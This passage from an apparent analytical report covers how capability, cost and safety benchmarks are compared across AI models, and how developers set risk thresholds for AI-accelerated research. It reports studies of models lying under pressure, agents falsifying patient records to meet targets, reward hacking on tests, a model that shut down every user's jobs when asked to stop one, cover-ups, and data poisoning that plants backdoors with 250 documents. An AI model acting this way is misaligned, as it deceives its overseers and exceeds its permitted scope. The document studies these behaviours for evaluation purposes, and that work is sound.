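where b gives the rate at which the price changes once the score is held constant. They calculated each price by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by the price per token. This matters for reasoning models, which may charge little per token but use a lot of them. The token prices covered April 2024 to October 2025.

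The main analysis left out any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition math problems. On a software engineering benchmark, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

These declines reflect cheaper chips and smaller profit margins as well as better methods. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the math problems. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year. Adjusting for that leaves declines of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which implies that algorithms improved around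 3x a year. This estimate is for inference, though it happens to match one of the estimates for training compute.

The 3x figure depends heavily on which models are included. When the researchers included all open-weight models, the adjusted result was 1.9x a year on the math problems and 0.85x on GPQA Diamond, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. They suggest that developers of models off the frontier were optimizing for other things, such as speed. This is plausible, but the frontier rule also biases the result toward falling prices, because it removes a new model that costs more than an older one and is no better, but keeps an old model after a cheaper one has overtaken it.

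They also compare their 3x yearly fall in price at constant accuracy with the 3.1-fold model gain in *Intelligence per Watt*, which is a rise in accuracy over two years. Because these are different quantities, the similarity is probably a coincidence.

A single rate also leaves out large differences between levels of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running a benchmark on a typical new model stayed flat or rose, because newer models tend to be larger and reason for longer.

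Prices can change without any change in the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on its index at the highest setting. Anthropic had just cut the price of rereading text the model had already processed, which lowered the cost per task by 27%, from what would have been about $5.16. Fable 5.1 was still 20% more expensive per task than its predecessor, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

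### Reporting the cost beside the score

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that test whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules. The first two versions use visual puzzles, and the third, ARC-AGI-3, uses games without instructions. ARC Prize's leaderboard plots each system's score against its cost, so the two don't have to be combined into one number.

On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Scores this close to 100% do little to show which model is better, so cost becomes more informative. *Results* doesn't list costs, but ARC Prize published detailed costs for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

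Those costs depend a lot on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098, on a standard harness that lets the model keep only its own notes. On a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817. More reasoning didn't always cost more. At low effort on the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% and cost $38,166, perhaps because a model takes more turns on a game it doesn't understand.

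The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepts that companies may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". That seems reasonable for describing what a model can do, but it makes small differences in cost between companies hard to interpret.

Comparisons with people are even more sensitive to what counts as a cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one completed. It also calculated that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents. The payment per attempt is about 19,000 times the electricity cost.

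### The case against ratios

Combining score and cost into one number can produce a perverse ranking. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported these 2025 results for ARC-AGI-1. The last column is the score divided by the cost.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1.00 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 | 129 |
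| GPT-5 Mini | 54.3% | $0.12 | 453 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 16.5% | $0.03 | 550 |

Ranking the models by points per dollar exactly reverses the order, so the weakest model comes first even though it fails five tasks out of six. Dividing any raw score by a resource is likely to do this, because scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the resource. Ten times the spending might add 15 points, which is too little to offset a denominator ten times larger.

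Such a ratio is useful when quantity can replace quality. Someone sending scam messages might prefer a thousand mediocre ones to ten excellent ones. A user could run GPT-5 Nano 17 times for the price of one GPT-5 attempt, but the extra attempts may not help with a puzzle that Nano can't solve. An assessor worried about a difficult cyberattack needs to know whether any model can carry it out, which a low-scoring model's high ratio doesn't show.

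Capability density avoids part of this problem. It compares a model with a reference model of equal performance, so a large model can have a high density if it is better than expected for its size. But density doesn't show how capable a model is, since a model with a density of 3 could have 4 billion parameters or 400 billion. Llama 3.1 405B was among the most capable open-weight models of 2024, but ranking models by density to look for danger would have put several weaker ones above it.

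### The best score at each budget

The alternative is to plot the best score available at each budget. All four models in the table would be on that curve, because none of them is both cheaper and better than another. The curve would show that a budget of 12 cents gets a score of 54%, and that doubling the budget from 51 cents to a dollar adds only about 2 points.

The horizontal gap between curves from two dates is the fall in price for a fixed score, which *The Price of Progress* estimates, and the vertical gap is the rise in score at a fixed budget. For example, GPT-5 Mini, released in August 2025, scored 4.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. That December, ARC Prize reported a score of 24% at the same price for the winner of its 2025 competition. The winning system was built specifically for these puzzles, so much of that gap probably wouldn't carry over to other tasks. Unlike a single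 annual rate, the curves can also show progress that is fast at one score or budget and slow at another.

The curve consists entirely of extreme results, so one contaminated score or promotional price can distort it. It can also omit the most expensive systems if the chart's cost limit is too low. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every GPT-6 Astra run cost more than $17,000, so applying that rule strictly would exclude them all.

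### Which budget matters for which risk?

Whether someone can run a model privately depends on how much memory they have. Once someone has the model on their own computer, its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw access. At 4 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier table would fit on an ordinary laptop, while DeepSeek V3 would need several large chips or a very unusual desktop. Parameter count is only a rough guide to the memory needed, because storing each parameter with fewer bits saves memory without changing the count.

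Price is more relevant to how widely misuse could spread, particularly when an attacker profits from volume. It should be measured per successful attempt, including the money spent on failed attempts and reasoning tokens. For a single attack with very large consequences, price may hardly matter. A well-funded group could pay $26,000, so an assessor should look at the best score achievable on any budget such a group could afford.

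Power limits what can run on a phone or another battery-powered device, and energy per answer limits how much work a data center can do with a fixed electricity supply. Neither limit matters much to one person using a desktop computer plugged into a wall socket.

Training compute helps show who could build a comparable model without relying on someone else's. The 8-billion-parameter model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more compute than most individuals could afford. If its developer publishes the parameters, the training cost no longer limits who can use the model, and the 4 GB of memory needed to run it matters more.

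## How should safety results be compared across models of different sizes?

A model's danger depends partly on its behavior, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, tells the truth, or breaks rules to finish a task. Safety benchmarks are meant to measure such behavior. Some of their scores rise as models get larger, some fall, and others hardly change. If a 70-billion-parameter model beats an 8-billion-parameter one on a safety benchmark, the better score may be due only to its size and not to anything its developer did to make it safer.

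### Separating safety from capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to distinguish gains in safety from gains in capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. From these they calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. It captured 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using the Spearman correlation, which runs from −100% (opposite order) to 100% (same order). They repeated this with training compute in place of the capability score for the 21 models that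 had a compute estimate.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
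| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. That figure is a little low as a threshold for saying that a safety benchmark tracks capability, because a component that captures 71% of the variation should correlate at about 84% (the square root of 0.71) with a typical benchmark used to build it. QuALITY also meets this higher threshold, and ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close.

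Ren and colleagues want developers to claim safety progress only for improvement beyond what greater capability would bring anyway. But they report correlations and don't calculate this additional improvement for each model.

Sometimes a better metric can do the separating. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. It has two parts:

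Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The Brier score's refinement term shrinks as a model gets more answers right. Suppose one model is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25. A second model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better Brier score of 0.05. Across the chat models, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score but only a 20.1% correlation with calibration error alone.

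A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure a real safety property, one that improves as models become more capable. For example, a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, which makes its users safer. Ren and colleagues suggest that in such cases safety researchers should spend their time on problems that scaling won't fix.

### Later studies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying separately from knowledge. Models first answer factual questions asked in a neutral way, then do tasks that pressure them to state something false. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier answer. Across 27 models, training compute correlated 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. But the benchmark doesn't count a lie when a model has no consistent answer to contradict. Smaller models know less, so this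 may explain some of their apparent honesty.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily models take unsafe actions in areas such as cybersecurity. It found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) analyzed residuals, which *Safetywashing* had not done. They ranked models on two safety tests and on capability (an average of MMLU and GPQA), predicted each safety rank from the capability rank, and checked whether the residuals from the two tests were correlated. For two tests of compliance with harmful requests, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. Models therefore seem to differ consistently in safety even after adjusting for capability, at least for this kind of behavior. Among companies with at least three models in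 the sample, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on a test of blackmail and leaking, and over half on a test of jailbreaks.

The same study shows that these correlations can change substantially as more models are added. Among 21 models, more capable ones behaved worse on the blackmail test (a correlation of −0.44), but among 40 the correlation was only −0.16, and the change itself could be due to chance. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other among the first seven models (−0.64), but the pattern disappeared with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. *Safetywashing* covers 26 chat models, and its correlations above 80% are more reliable than its weaker ones.

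### Safe, or unable to act?

Small models can also look safe because they aren't capable enough to complete harmful tasks. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the study by Wang and colleagues, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, ranked as the safest on this benchmark. Low capability can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Nemo is similarly weak and ranked near the bottom for safety.

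Tang, Zhang and colleagues (*Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, 2026) built a test that separates safety from incapability. They collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next tap matters, such as when a payment screen appears although the user only asked to download a song. An agent can take the safe action (in this example, asking first), take the unsafe one (paying), or do nothing relevant. The main analysis used 684 of these cases.

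| Agent | Avoids harm | Takes the safe action | Does nothing relevant | Safe when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 90.5% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM 9B scored slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on avoiding harm, but it took the safe action less than a third as often. Across eight agents, general skill at using phones had a correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but only 0.24 with choosing the safe action once the agent acted.

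Tang and colleagues also hid the screenshots from some of the agents. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because the agents mostly stopped doing anything relevant. A benchmark that counts only harmful outcomes would score this as a safety improvement, although withholding screenshots is not a safety technique. A weak agent's good safety record may also disappear as soon as its developer improves its vision.

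### Does misconduct increase with size?

Models in one family share much of their design and training, so comparing them removes some of the differences between developers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 workplace tasks in which an honest agent would often miss its target. In one, the agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified, and the agent could edit the patients' records. Each task had one version that demanded the result and another that only encouraged it, so each model completed 80 runs.

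OpenAI's gpt-oss misbehaved in 28.8% of runs at 20 billion parameters and in 36.2% at 120 billion. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 instead fell with size, from 43.8% at 27 billion parameters to 28.8% for the larger Max-Preview. The gpt-oss gap is only six runs out of 80, well within chance, and the Qwen gap of 12 runs is borderline. Changes between model generations were also inconsistent, with misconduct rising in four model families and falling in five.

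Training can matter much more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model, did so in 13.9%. The two models have the same number of parameters. *EvalSafetyGap* draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from cheating rates across different models, which seems right.

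Some studies find that stronger models cheat less. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, since a large gap suggests the agent wrote code to pass the visible tests instead of doing the job. The gap shrank as capability rose but never reached zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models but can't rule out that the cheating has moved to harder tasks. A fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve, and a model that can solve a problem honestly has less to gain from cheating. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks at the edge of its own ability.

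However, further training may make larger models unsafe more easily than smaller ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes 13 models that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. This effect increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67), mainly because of models above 200 billion parameters, while the smallest models barely changed. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained six sizes of Qwen3 on their own outputs. The smaller versions initially complied with more harmful requests. After the training, the 32-billion-parameter version was worse by 64 and 65 percentage points on two tests, while the 0.6-billion-parameter version had slightly improved. Testing only the original models would have made the largest look like the safer choice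 for a customer who planned to train it further.

Size may also change the kind of mistakes a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can come from bias, where it gives the same wrong answer every time, or from variance, where its answers scatter. One study measured incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. It estimated each question's difficulty from the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

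Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. If total error drops from 0.40 to 0.20 and variance drops from 0.20 to 0.12, incoherence rises from 50% to 60%. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their evidence on size comes mostly from exam questions and an artificial optimization task, which have clear correct answers. They worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a model toward a badly chosen goal.

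### Poisoned data: share or count?

A safety result can also reverse depending on the unit of measurement. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful documents where a developer will collect training text, sometimes to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Earlier research assumed the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which made larger models look harder to attack because they train on more data.

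Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on half or double that amount. They tried to plant a fairly harmless backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. This failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

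| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned documents that sufficed | 250 | 250 |
| Share of training tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

The last row is based on the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, attacking the larger model would take about 22 times as much material. It took no more, and larger training sets may give an attacker more places to plant it. Someone who reported only the share of poisoned data would conclude that a given number of documents mattered less as models grew, even though the attacker's effort depends on the number of documents.

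When Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B to make it comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. But the largest model they pretrained had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents would be enough to backdoor a frontier model. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

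### Rate and total harm

Rates of misconduct have a similar weakness, because people may give a safer model more work and more freedom. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview called it the company's best-aligned model so far on essentially every available measure, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model Anthropic had released.

Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients may end up in greater danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it does misbehave. Users often find its work harder to follow, and because it is usually reliable, they give it more access and check on it less.

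Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user. Clear cases of the model covering up what it had done appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. On tests that separated the model's tendencies from its abilities, even these earlier versions looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk they posed when it first deployed them internally, partly because it was hard to imitate long sessions on networked computers in its automated tests.

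The arithmetic behind this is simple:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of misconduct × average harm per incident

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2 of every 10,000 tasks and handles 100,000 tasks a month. Its successor misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000, but people trust it with 1 million tasks a month.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misconduct per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 1 |
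| Incidents per month | 20 | 100 |
| Harm per incident (old model = 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Total harm | 20 | 300 |

The new model causes five times as many incidents. If each does three times as much damage, because the model has more access and skill, total harm is 15 times higher. To keep total harm constant, the developer would have had to cut the rate of misconduct 30-fold.

The successor is still the better choice for anyone with a fixed job to do, provided they give it no more access than the old model had. A company choosing a model for 1,000 routine tasks should compare failure rates. A developer or regulator responsible for the consequences of all the model's use needs the total number of failures, and ideally an estimate of how many would have happened without the model, since people or worse models might have done some of those tasks and made mistakes too.

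Ordinary benchmarks can't measure rates this low. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misconduct in its 80 runs on the workplace tasks, but because those runs covered only 40 different scenarios, the statistical upper limit on its failure rate was 8.8%. If a model had one incident per 10,000 tasks, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as estimates of how often incidents happen in real use.

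### When adjusting for capability is right

Adjusting for capability can hide the danger that comes from capability itself. Suppose that, given their general capability, a small model should score 30% on a test of hazardous biology and a frontier model should score 80%, and both do. Both have a residual of zero, but only the frontier model may know enough to help someone build a weapon. *Safetywashing* reports correlations of −81% to −88% between WMDP, a test of this kind, and capability, so the usual adjustment would remove most of the difference between models. Ren and colleagues don't recommend using it that way. They point out that greater capability can make a model both more truthful and more useful as a weapon, so overall risk may not fall.

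Decisions about whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it should rest on unadjusted safety results, just as they should rest on unadjusted capability scores. The assessor needs to know what the model can do, how often it misbehaves, and how much access it will have.

Adjustment is appropriate when trying to identify what caused a safety score. A developer that credits a new training method with reducing misconduct should compare models of equal capability or, better, train the same model with and without the method. Adjustment is also appropriate when a test counts failures as safe behavior, as with AutoGLM 9B, although recording safe choices and failures separately is better than correcting the total afterward. Adjustment also helps predict whether a good safety record will last. If a model is harmless mainly because it can't do much, its developer should expect the record to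 get worse with the next, more capable version.

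## How do AI companies use these measures in their risk assessments?

Developers can't repeat every test for dangerous capabilities after each small change to a model, so they need a rule for when a model has changed enough to test again. The earliest company frameworks based this rule on effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). More recently, Anthropic began using a capability index to check whether AI systems are speeding up AI research.

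### When to test again

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations each time effective compute doubled. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind chose a sixfold increase. DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can add abilities while barely increasing total compute.

A rule like this needs a safety buffer, meaning a warning score low enough that a model just below it can't become dangerous before the next round of tests. Suppose, as before, that models become dangerous at about 58% on a benchmark where ten times the compute adds 0.8 log-odds. Six times the compute adds 0.62 log-odds, so a company that tests at every sixfold increase should treat 43% as a warning. Testing more often allows a higher warning score, which causes fewer false alarms.

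The faster effective compute grows, the shorter the time between tests. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 6x, effective compute grows 30x a year. A fourfold increase then takes ln(4) / ln(30) = 0.41 years, or about five months. The last three columns below show the months between tests for different rates of efficiency growth, with training compute growing 5x a year.

| Trigger | Warning score | Efficiency grows 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
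|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 52% | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 4x | 46% | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 6x | 43% | 7.9 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

In practice, compute grows in jumps. A company that trains its next model with 20 times the effective compute of its last one will overshoot the buffer unless it also tests partway through training.

Effective compute is also hard to know in advance. OpenAI's o1 far outscored GPT-4o after little extra training, so a trigger based on raw compute would have missed it. A trigger based on effective compute would have caught it, but only after someone had measured how good o1 was, so the rule is partly circular. Anthropic largely accepted this in its October 2024 revision. It kept the fourfold figure but inferred the increase from quick automated tests, then used the results to decide whether to run more demanding ones.

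DeepMind dropped its sixfold rule in February 2025 in favor of regular testing, with extra tests for models that seem to be an exceptional advance. Two months later, OpenAI made its evaluations depend on whether a new release could plausibly reach one of its danger thresholds. Under a policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also explain how that changes the assessment.

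The newer triggers are an improvement because they respond to capability, whatever its source. But they don't specify a figure for how much better a model has to be, so an outsider can't easily tell when a company should have tested and didn't. Much now depends on judgment, as the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows. Early signs during training suggested that the model was unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to it.

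### Detecting a change of pace

Ho and colleagues' "Rosetta Stone" paper also proposed a way to detect faster progress from capability scores. The method plots the scores of record-setting models against their release dates and fits two straight lines, one to the earlier models and one to the later ones. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means progress is twice as fast as before. On real data, the method found a slope ratio of 1.95, with the change in April 2024.

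The method's 38% false-alarm rate in simulations limits what an alarm can show. If the pace really doubled in one period out of four and the method never missed a doubling, every 100 periods would produce 25 correct alarms and about 29 false ones (38% of the other 75). Slightly more than half of all alarms would be wrong, so an alarm is a reason to look for other evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took a more cautious approach, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four capability measures and checking how well they predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the four. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

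The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures rely heavily on math and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much on other kinds of work.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic watches for acceleration because it worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which then produces even better systems. Under its policy as of April 2026, a model would cross the threshold if it could either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its most serious threshold for self-improvement higher, at about five times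 the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward Anthropic's threshold. A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, but neither starts the loop. Anthropic therefore uses overall acceleration mainly to rule the danger out. If progress hasn't sped up, AI probably isn't speeding it up much, and if it has, the company investigates why. This approach is reasonable, but it could miss a case where AI assistance offsets a slowdown in hiring or compute growth. The overall pace would then stay the same while the company came to depend on its models for progress.

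Anthropic turned to the trend partly because its older tests had stopped being useful. In those tests, it gave models a set of research tasks and treated failure as evidence that a model couldn't speed up research much. Mythos Preview beat the top human performance levels on every task. On one, making a training program run faster, it achieved an average speedup of 52x. A 4x speedup represents four to eight hours of expert work.

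In a more informative outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. But Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The task was also unusually easy to verify, so the result probably overstates the model's research ability.

### The bend at Mythos Preview

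Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, combines scores from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of those benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so the model's score has large error bars. Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores of its own record-setting models, and did this three times, with the break between the lines at a different one of the three models released before Mythos Preview each time.

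The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. The pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview. The higher ratio depends almost entirely on one model and a short interval, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic was improving over a longer period.

Mythos Preview's distance from the old trend line is easier to interpret. The model scored 5.8 points above the line, which rose 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic also refitted the index at each earlier release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model appears to break from the trend when it is released. The company accepted that the trend had steepened but gave four reasons for concluding that AI-driven research hadn't doubled the pace of progress.

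The most direct reason was that the people who made the gains said they had done so without significant help from AI. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish but shared more of them with external reviewers.

The company also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. This means that a model could cross the threshold months before this showed up in the trend.

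Anthropic looked into early reports of major research contributions by the model and found that several were overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that following up on positive claims creates some selection bias. It might have overlooked contributions that nobody thought to report.

The remaining reason concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than 2x, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of roughly 40x.

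Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR arrives at a much lower requirement in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In her model, the rate at which researchers find more efficient methods depends equally on their labor and on the compute available for experiments, so quadrupling labor would only double that rate. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency normally grows 6x, that doubling would raise the total pace of progress by about half.

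To double the total pace without faster growth in compute, efficiency gains would have to come about 2.9 times as fast, which would take roughly 8.4 (2.9²) times the labor. Cotra's range is 4x to 9x at first, rising to perhaps 10x as the easier discoveries run out. The same calculation would give Anthropic's figure of 40x if labor had less effect, with an exponent of about 0.3 instead of 0.5.

Cotra says that by November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from internal models. Before adjusting for discoveries becoming harder to make, that implies overall progress at 2.3 times the old pace with her exponent but only 1.6 times with the exponent implied by Anthropic's figure, so the choice of exponent can determine which side of the threshold the same survey answer falls on.

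The survey answers are also weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) criticized the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it.

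Anthropic relied mainly on its experience using Mythos Preview, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model reran identical code dozens of times and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model.

### What happened next

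Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars. It didn't change the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that set a new record. Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the most capable model it had trained, stayed above the old trend line but didn't bend the trend further.

By the time of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic was reporting the AECI trend alongside internal measures of its AI research. It did the same in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up internal research was "in line with current trends" and that the model remained well below the company's human researchers. The model's AECI score was on the trend line that began with Mythos Preview.

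The fact that a model is on trend is reassuring only if the trend is safe. If the pace of progress had doubled in the spring, a model in September could match the new pace exactly even though progress was twice as fast as before. A threshold for acceleration therefore needs a fixed baseline.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has one. According to Cotra, a model meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

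- The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

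The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance for risk, but it can determine whether a company reports crossing a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

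METR staff then worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks to investigate the pace directly. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4.

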